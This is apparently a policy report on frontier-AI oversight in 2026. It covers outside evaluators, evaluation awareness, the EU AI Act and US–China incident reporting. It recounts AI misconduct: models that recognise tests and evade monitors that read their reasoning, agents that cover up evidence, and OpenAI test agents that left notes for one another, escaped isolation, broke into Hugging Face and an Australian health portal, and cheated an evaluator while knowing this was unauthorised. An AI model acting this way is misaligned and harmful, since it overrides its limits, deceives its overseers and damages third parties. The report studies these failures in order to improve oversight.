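Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies do not make standard safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. If she is right, the accord's auditors lack reliable methods as well as a common standard. Cotra would rather have companies publish more of their evidence so that many researchers can debate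 it and develop standards through that debate. However, some of the evidence would help competitors or attackers.

### More access, and more to redact

On 15 October, five days before METR published its review, Anthropic announced a different arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" so that evaluators would understand its systems nearly as well as the company does. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic can still require them to leave out certain sensitive findings.

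The first results appeared on 5 November and concerned *automated R&D*, the use of AI to speed up AI research. METR had seen a private version of the August report and much other unpublished data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. A company that judges its own thresholds has an incentive to decide that it has not reached them, and here an outsider with good access came to a less reassuring view.

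The public can check little of the reasoning behind such views. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely in a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR added that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure about it.

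The October review was published without redactions but drew on limited access. The November study drew on deep access, but redactions removed most of its best evidence, so its readers have to place more trust in METR. Whether METR deserves that trust depends partly on who funds it. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Funding is less of a problem for METR than for CAISI, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, several times CAISI's reported budget. METR's security also matters, because an evaluator that knows several companies' secrets is an attractive target. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

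### When models know they are being tested

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, weakens almost every kind of evidence described so far. Testers usually look for it in the model's written reasoning, where the model may remark that a scenario seems artificial. Such a remark shows that the model noticed, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it did not, because a model does not necessarily write down everything that affects its behaviour.

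The problem seems to be growing. In November 2026 OpenAI found that its new model GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested than its predecessor did. According to the system card, OpenAI's description of the model's safety tests, the new model was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The two findings together are worse than either alone, because reading the reasoning is the main way to spot evaluation awareness. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its *Risk Report* that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

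After the Mythos 5 incident, AISI and Anthropic both investigated whether other models would behave in the same way. XenoSpectrum reports that they agreed Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested and that newer models behaved better, but disagreed about why. Better training may have improved the newer models' conduct, or those models may have been better at recognising a test. The same test scores support both explanations, but a regulator would treat the first as a success and the second as a warning.

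To measure how much a model's behaviour depends on its awareness of being tested, testers would have to vary how artificial a test looks while keeping the temptation to misbehave the same. If the model misbehaves more as the scenario becomes more realistic, awareness explains some of its better behaviour in the artificial versions. The most realistic material is a record of real use, which only the company has. Cotra raises a related worry that training may simply have taught models how to do well on the benchmarks that companies report.

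Believing that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. In the four incidents that Anthropic found in its transcripts, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet, and it got into real systems. A model that thinks nothing is real may take risks it would otherwise avoid, so tests can overstate the danger as well as understate it.

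### Models that only the company uses

METR argued in January 2025 that pre-release testing is based on a mistaken assumption that danger begins with release, because a model can do harm while it is still inside the company. Thieves can steal its weights, staff can misuse it, and an agent with access to the company's computers can act against instructions. A scheme that covers only models due for release would not cover Model 2, for example, because Anthropic has no plans to release it.

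Some outside tests do get this far. CAISI's evaluations of unreleased models may be among them, though NIST does not say how early CAISI gets access to the models. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot on agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) deals with the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without their developer's knowledge or control. For the pilot, METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to unpublished information. That access is much closer to what a monitor needs than an interface to a finished product, but the pilot covered only a single month.

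Testers can also attack the monitoring that companies use on their own agents. One METR employee spent three weeks doing this at Anthropic, and in October METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, done with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Both exercises found several new weaknesses. These tests avoid part of the problem with evaluation awareness because they measure whether the company would notice misbehaviour, and the model doesn't have to misbehave during the test. They do depend on good records, however, and METR warned in October that AI systems had begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour and that companies should protect their logs as carefully as any other critical system.

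The safeguards that outsiders test on a public model may not apply at all inside the company. The Next Web, citing Anthropic's own disclosure, reported that the company's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations with its models, about 133 million in total, from May 2025 to April 2026. Someone testing the public version during those months would have found the filters on.

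Anthropic reviews models before its staff start to use them, but it conducts that review itself. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised the company for adopting a compliance framework with no binding provisions on internal use. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the exchange that followed, in which Dario Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility has some value when nobody yet knows which internal rules work. But it also means that METR's staff can report what they see in Anthropic's offices, subject to redaction, and the company can keep using the model. Developers that took no part in METR's pilot, including xAI, Microsoft and every Chinese company, did not have to give METR even this level of access.

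## The European Union's AI Act: a binding law with inspection powers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a company that offers a frontier model in Europe to test the model, report serious incidents and give officials access on request. The company is therefore less free to refuse EU evaluators than to refuse METR or CAISI. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. Enforcement starts a year later for models that were already on the market when the duties began (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

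### Which models come under the strictest rules

The Act has rules for all *general-purpose AI models*, meaning models that can do many tasks and be built into many products. Their developers must document them and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Heavier duties apply to models with *systemic risk*. Systemic risks, as defined in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, are specific to the most capable models and could cause widespread harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society.

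A model can enter this category in two ways, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The law presumes that a model belongs in it if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. In 2024, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* estimated that training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros. The Commission may adjust the threshold, since improvements in training methods make it outdated.

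The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, under the procedure reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*. The Commission can therefore learn about a model while it is still in training, earlier than under most of the voluntary schemes. But it relies on the developer for this notice, and officials would struggle to discover a large training run that a company did not report.

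### What the developer must do, and how the Code spells it out

The developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. It must assess and reduce the systemic risks that developing, selling or using the model could create. It must also protect the model and its hardware against attack and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay".

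Under the Act, an incident is serious only if it involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the definition, which excludes near misses, as does the World Internet Conference's.

These duties are brief and general, and a voluntary Code of Practice turns them into procedures. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter is meant only for developers of the most advanced models. They write a framework that explains how they will judge whether a risk is acceptable, and they show the AI Office an unredacted copy. The framework has to consider four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and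 nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

For each model, the company then sends the AI Office a report on its tests and safeguards, normally by the time the model goes on the market. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The White House accord also directs companies to hire outside evaluators, but under the Code a public authority receives an account of their findings.

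The Code also sets specific deadlines to define "undue delay". A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, so a company with poor internal monitoring can report an incident later without missing the deadline.

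### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. As of January 2026, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either, according to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

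A company that does not sign the Code is still bound by the Act. It can't use the Code as an accepted way to show compliance, so it has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Meta may face more questions from the Commission as a result, but the Commission cannot fine it for declining to sign.

### What the Commission can do

The main powers are in Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101, which the European Commission publishes on its AI Act site.

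| Article | What the Commission may do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | It learns what the company writes down, though a misleading answer can bring a fine |
| 92 | Evaluate a model through an interface or other technical means, including its source code, and appoint outside experts | It must consult a board of member states, and either lack sufficient information or be investigating a systemic risk |
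| 93 | Require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | For risk reduction, an evaluation must first have raised "serious and substantiated concern" |
| 101 | Fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The company must have acted intentionally or negligently, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine |

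For any company with a turnover above €500 million, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, which is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing to give its evaluators access to a model, a power that no voluntary tester has.

The Commission doesn't have to examine a model to punish a company for skipping its risk assessment, but it must evaluate the model before it can order the company to reduce a systemic risk. Its ability to act on a danger therefore depends on having people who can evaluate models well. It may also settle a case by making a company's own promises binding, a step with no equivalent in the White House accord.

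In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the "Digital Omnibus on AI" (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*). The amendment did not change the duties for frontier models, the four powers or the fines, but it gave the AI Office stronger powers over AI *systems*, meaning finished products such as chatbots, when the same company makes both the system and the underlying model. These let officials enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company resists, they can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

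These are inspection powers in the ordinary sense, but they are of limited use for frontier risks. Officials can use them to enforce the rules for AI systems, such as the bans on certain uses and the duty to label AI-generated content, but not the duties to evaluate and secure the underlying model. The powers also apply only within the EU, so officials could search a company's Dublin office but not its data centre in Texas.

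### The first four months

The AI Office's model evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The July amendment entitles the office to "adequate resources" but does not specify an amount and leaves the budget to the usual procedure. The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

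The AI Office also opened ways for others to bring it information. Members of the public can complain, whistleblowers can report in confidence, and companies that build on someone else's model can allege that its developer has broken the rules. An employee who sees a company using an unsafe model internally may be more useful to the AI Office than any formal report, because the company writes those reports itself.

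The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission confirmed them on 1 September. The requests went to more than 30 companies and covered safety, security and copyright, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their heavier duties. The office has roughly one evaluator for each company that had to answer, so it will probably have to choose a few cases to examine closely.

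It has paid most attention to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents got into other organisations' systems during tests. On 11 September, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier told such companies to "get their house in order" and said that the EU could recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). In October, Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said that the AI Office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, adds that officials had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient.

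By early December the Commission had not opened a formal case or imposed a fine under the frontier rules. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing cases against both companies and could open them that month or in January.

The incidents also raised doubts about the reporting duty. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). OpenAI had signed the Code, and the duty to report had applied for almost a year. If Benifei is right, either the duty did not cover a model still in testing or it failed in one of its first serious cases.

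### Where the law's reach ends

The AI Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the European Commission's guidance. The EU has no authority over a laboratory in San Francisco or Hangzhou, but it controls access to a market of about 450 million people. Companies from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it whom officials can contact.

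The AI Act works best on companies with many European customers. The Act also covers a Chinese developer that lets anyone download its model's weights, because a free release counts as placing a model on the market. But if the developer earns little in Europe and has no assets there, the Commission may be unable to collect a fine. An order to withdraw the model also would not remove the copies people already have.

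The Act excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. A developer that never offers its best model in Europe may therefore have no obligations to the AI Office for that model. Internal use can still count as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights. A model that only helps a company's researchers design the next model is a borderline case, and the company has a strong incentive to treat it as exempt.

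The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a private company runs them. A company that sells the same model to an army and to the public still has to follow the rules for the public version.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers agents that escape from a test, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. A company can argue that the research exclusion applies because it was testing an unreleased model. The European Commission can reply that developers must assess risks from a model's development as well as its use, and that its guidelines count a model's life from the start of its main training run. That reply is stronger if the company later sold the model in Europe, and weak if nobody outside the company ever used it. The guidelines are not binding, as the Commission's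 *General FAQ* acknowledges, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

The answer will affect more than these two companies. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed a similar incident in September, in which a Gemini model got into three companies' systems during a test. If the Court reads the exclusion broadly, the AI Office will have strong powers over finished products but very little power over the stage at which all these incidents happened.

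### Does the law drive firms away or set a standard?

Critics say that the Act keeps new models out of Europe or slows the companies that build them. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its next models for images and text in the EU because the regulatory environment was "unpredictable". But Meta's main complaint concerned data-protection law, so the case is weak evidence about the AI Act's effects.

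EU lawmakers have conceded part of the criticism. In the Digital Omnibus, they wrote that delayed standards and slow national authorities had made compliance "heavier than expected", and they postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 or later. But they did not use the same law to relax the frontier rules. Paperwork is probably a minor cost for a company that spends tens of millions of euros or more on a training run. A delayed release could cost it more, since a rival may release a better model in the meantime.

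Comparing release dates in Europe and elsewhere would provide better evidence, though the companies' other reasons for holding back products would complicate the comparison. It would also help to know which versions of the models were available in the EU, but the Commission declined to say when asked in September, as Cornelißen notes.

Supporters expect the opposite effect. Companies often apply EU rules everywhere because running two versions of a product costs more, a pattern the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect". Frontier models seem to fit this pattern, since few developers would train a separate model for Europe, and a company that protects its weights from theft to comply with EU rules also protects people elsewhere. The effect is weaker for filters and usage monitoring, which a company can switch on in one region and leave off in another.

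The signatures are the best evidence for this view. Most of the large American developers signed the Code, though xAI accepted only its safety chapter. California and New York have since passed their own reporting laws. But the Code may have followed company practice as much as it changed it, since METR had counted 12 companies with published safety policies four months before the Code appeared. No large Chinese developer has signed the Code. So far the Act has probably influenced what American companies write down more than how they test. That could change if a case over the summer's incidents made OpenAI or Anthropic alter how they isolate unreleased models in California.

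## The July 2026 agent breach and the US–China incident channel

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. Two months later the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, but by early December neither had announced that the channel was working.

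### What the agents did

OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards, as testers often do. An internal research model that the company never meant to release did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, played a smaller part.

Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead, they left notes for one another on an internal service, got onto the internet through it, and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers. They broke in using login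 details left exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems, then ran code on dozens of servers and copied four private code repositories.

The agents seem to have been after little more than test answers. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But some agents noted in their reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised, and the attack continued. Clearer instructions might help with an agent that breaks a rule by accident, but are less likely to help with one that recognises the rule and breaks it anyway.

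OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during this test could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. This is reassuring for ChatGPT's users, but less so for internal testing, where the company deliberately leaves such protections off.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN group of 40 experts that Bengio co-chairs, made the breach the subject of its first thematic brief. Researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue that goal and an environment that allowed it. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned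 that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could stop more capable ones.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel presented a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglected ordinary corporate liability. OpenAI's timeline partly supports them, because its staff had at least two chances to stop the tests before the agents reached Hugging Face. But the panel also said that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity, and a company's carelessness does not rule out misalignment in its model.

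### Who knew, and when

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The Australian dates come from *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* (Kanchwala, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who found out |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file | Apparently nobody |
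| Late May | Agents get onto the internet | An internal OpenAI team, which sees some of this and some of the notes |
| June | An agent gets into an Australian government health portal | Apparently nobody in the Australian government |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert | On-call staff, who trace it to the test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–7 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal service, repair it and resume testing | OpenAI's security team, and the maker of the software, whom OpenAI tells about a flaw |
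| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, by 16 July at the latest |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | The public, but not whose agents they were |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents | OpenAI's leaders and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes a first account | The public |
| 10 September | OpenAI reports the June access to Australia | The Australian government |
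| 23 September | Australia's prime minister discloses it | The Australian public |

The team that noticed the agents' notes in May had information that the security staff needed in July. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the notes or understand their significance. They fixed the flaws they could see and restarted the tests, and the agents were back on the internet within a day or so. The company concedes some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) noted the same gap.

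On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again because it had found Hugging Face credentials among files its own agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation. The companies identified the source of the break-in by comparing evidence directly, and neither could easily have identified it alone.

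It is harder to establish when governments found out. On 23 July, the FBI declined to comment (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) reports that OpenAI also disclosed the events to the EU's AI Office. This doesn't necessarily contradict Benifei's complaint that the EU learned of the breach from a blog post, since the formal report could have come after the post.

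Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour and published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's full report. The UN panel drew on their work, but OpenAI remained the main source for what its staff had known and decided.

### The Australian government portal

On 23 September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal for data about Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI said its review had found no evidence of access to patient records, but that the agent had reached aggregate data and file names (Compton, 2026, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website*). Albanese said some of the files were restricted.

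Albanese was angry about the delay as well as the breach. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that nearly three months passed before OpenAI told the government. Albanese complained that this was too long, according to both Fortune and ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). OpenAI answered that it had notified officials after discovering the activity. If it discovered the activity only shortly before 10 September, the main problem was slow detection, and a reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not have helped. If it knew in July or August, such a deadline could have led it to tell the government weeks earlier. After OpenAI notified it, the government took another 13 days to tell the public.

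In a 28 July update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) mentioned "a few accounts accessed as part of other evaluations" and promised to notify the owners of affected services. It said it had found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face breach, and it still ranks that breach as the worst on its running page, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. But OpenAI's ranking by technical severity may differ from a government's. Reading file names on a health ministry's server is a small intrusion technically, but a government may consider it more serious because the ministry belongs to a foreign state.

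### What state law required OpenAI to report

California, where OpenAI is based, already had a reporting law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A large developer that fails to report risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

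The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them without permission, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where a catastrophic risk means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
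- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Nobody was hurt in July, so only the deception clause could have covered the breach. The agents got round OpenAI's controls, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* adds that they cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. ExploitGym was designed to provoke hacking, not deception. But OpenAI could argue that the agents were deceiving a grading program rather than the company, or that their behaviour did not make a catastrophe materially more likely. The law also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold.

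If the breach was reportable and the deadline ran from 20 July, OpenAI had until 4 August to report it to California, two weeks after disclosing it publicly. The state exempts these reports from its public records law, so a journalist cannot use that law to find out whether OpenAI filed one. From 2027, the state's emergency office will publish an annual summary that omits company names.

New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report and uses a similar definition. They will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services starting on 1 January 2027, so the requirement did not apply to the July 2026 breach.

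Neither state requires anyone to tell a foreign government. California's emergency office may pass a report to the federal government, which could pass it to Australia or China, but every step after the company's own report is optional.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Two months after the breach, the American and Chinese governments took up the subject of AI incidents. They had agreed in May to hold talks on AI. In July, former American officials argued that such talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chinese officials can presumably hope to learn the same about the United States, so both sides have reason to attend but disclose little.

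Bessent pursued the idea of a channel at economic talks the weekend before Xi's state visit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

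The leaders finished their summit without a formal AI agreement, as noted by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*. The commitment to a channel appears instead in two separate government statements, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes:

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
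|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also said that both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text doesn't use it. Since the American term just means AI, the two statements probably describe the same channel. A larger problem is that neither statement defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what each side would tell the other. China's account of the whole summit filled only one page, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*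 (2026).

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, immediately said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the result as a narrow deal on AI incidents. That seems right, since both governments promised to talk but accepted no inspections.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent gave a little more detail in a speech on 10 November. He said the two governments had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and that he expected them to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. He wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". "Serious incidents" sounds broader than the "national security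 threats" of the September proposal, but he defined neither term.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, while Trump named super intelligence as an area for cooperation. In an interview the next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement covers military conduct and provides no way to report an accident. Bessent also called Chinese models used in cyberattacks "dangerous" in the interview. Washington had tightened its restrictions on AI chips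 for China that week.

Neither account mentions a working channel or a separate session of the dialogue. The leaders' conversation could count as the promised November exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. But there is no public sign that officials have met to work out the details, or that either side could send an alert today, though the two governments may have made arrangements in private. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December and could announce any such arrangements there.

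### What a working channel needs

If an American company's agent got into a Chinese hospital's network, an official in Washington would need to know whether this counted as an AI incident, whether it was serious enough to report, whom to contact and how soon, and whether the contact had to answer. The United States has settled such questions before, with Moscow in the 1963 hotline agreement and with most of the world in the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents.

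| Part | US–China AI channel, early December 2026 | Moscow–Washington hotline, 1963 | Nuclear accident convention, 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Not public | Any emergency | An accident that releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material |
| Threshold | Not public; the US proposed "national security threats" | The leaders' judgement | A release across a border that could matter for safety in another state |
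| Staff | Not public | Operators at both ends around the clock | Named contact points, always available |
| Deadline | Not public | Prompt delivery to the head of government | "Forthwith", with no number of hours |
| Duty to answer | Not public | None | Prompt answers to affected states, as far as practicable |

The hotline was set up after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the Americans needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Nicknamed the "red telephone", it was a teleprinter link that operators tested every hour. It worked without a definition or threshold because only the leaders used it and they could decide for themselves what was urgent. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American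 aircraft heading for the ship were going to investigate. Bessent says he wants to prevent the kind of misunderstanding those flights could have caused.

The hotline did not oblige either side to report anything. In 1971, after eight years with a reliable line, the two governments promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised event that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. If a US–China line existed, Washington and Beijing could likewise add a reporting duty later.

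The 1986 convention is closer to what an AI incident needs, because it covers accidents at facilities that private companies may run. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Governments adopted the convention five months later, and both the United States and China have joined it. A state must notify the countries that an accident may affect, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, and give the time, place and nature of the accident. The convention has no penalty for failing to notify, but radiation drifts across borders and instruments can detect it, so a government that says nothing is likely to be found out. Australia, by contrast, seems to have learned of the agent in its portal only because OpenAI told it.

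An imperfect threshold for AI can still be useful. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* grades warnings of loss of control from Level 0, for normal operation, to Level 5, for a fundamental compromise of the means of control. Two governments could agree to call each other when a warning reaches a certain level. They would still argue about borderline cases, but officials would have a starting point for deciding whether to call.

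A line is also useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon over the Atlantic, the American defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing declined. Kelly and colleagues argue in their title for "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis, and the refused call is an example of what can happen without one. Both governments appear to know about the problem, since the September summit also produced a promise to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications.

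### What an alert would have changed in July

Even if the channel had worked perfectly, Washington could hardly have alerted Beijing before 20 July, when OpenAI first connected its agents to the break-in. OpenAI told the public a day later, so an alert would have given China at most a day's head start, and the agents had already left Hugging Face's systems a week earlier. Chinese developers could learn much more from OpenAI's published report than from a short confidential message, including how to avoid the same mistakes in their own tests.

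It is also unclear whether either government would have thought the breach worth an alert. One American company's agents had broken into another American company, and Washington's proposed threshold required a threat to national security. OpenAI at first understood the breach mainly as a cybersecurity incident. An official who agreed might have told only the usual cybersecurity contacts abroad, or no one abroad at all.

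The channel would have mattered more if the agents had attacked a Chinese company instead. By 13 July, Chinese investigators might have suspected an American intelligence agency. Calling Washington could have been the quickest way to find out, and direct contact between technical staff could have settled the matter, as it did between OpenAI and Hugging Face. But on 13 July OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing. If the White House had asked, OpenAI might have honestly denied involvement, and the White House might have passed that denial on to Beijing. The White House would have had to retract it a week later, and Beijing might then have been less likely to believe the next denial.

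A government can therefore answer truthfully only if its companies detect incidents quickly and have to report them. California's 15-day reporting deadline would be far too slow for such a crisis, and the state does not have to tell Washington what it learns. Preventing the breach would have required someone to act on what OpenAI's staff saw on 27 June or 5 July, before any outsider was known to have been harmed. A channel for serious incidents would probably exclude those events because they were near misses.

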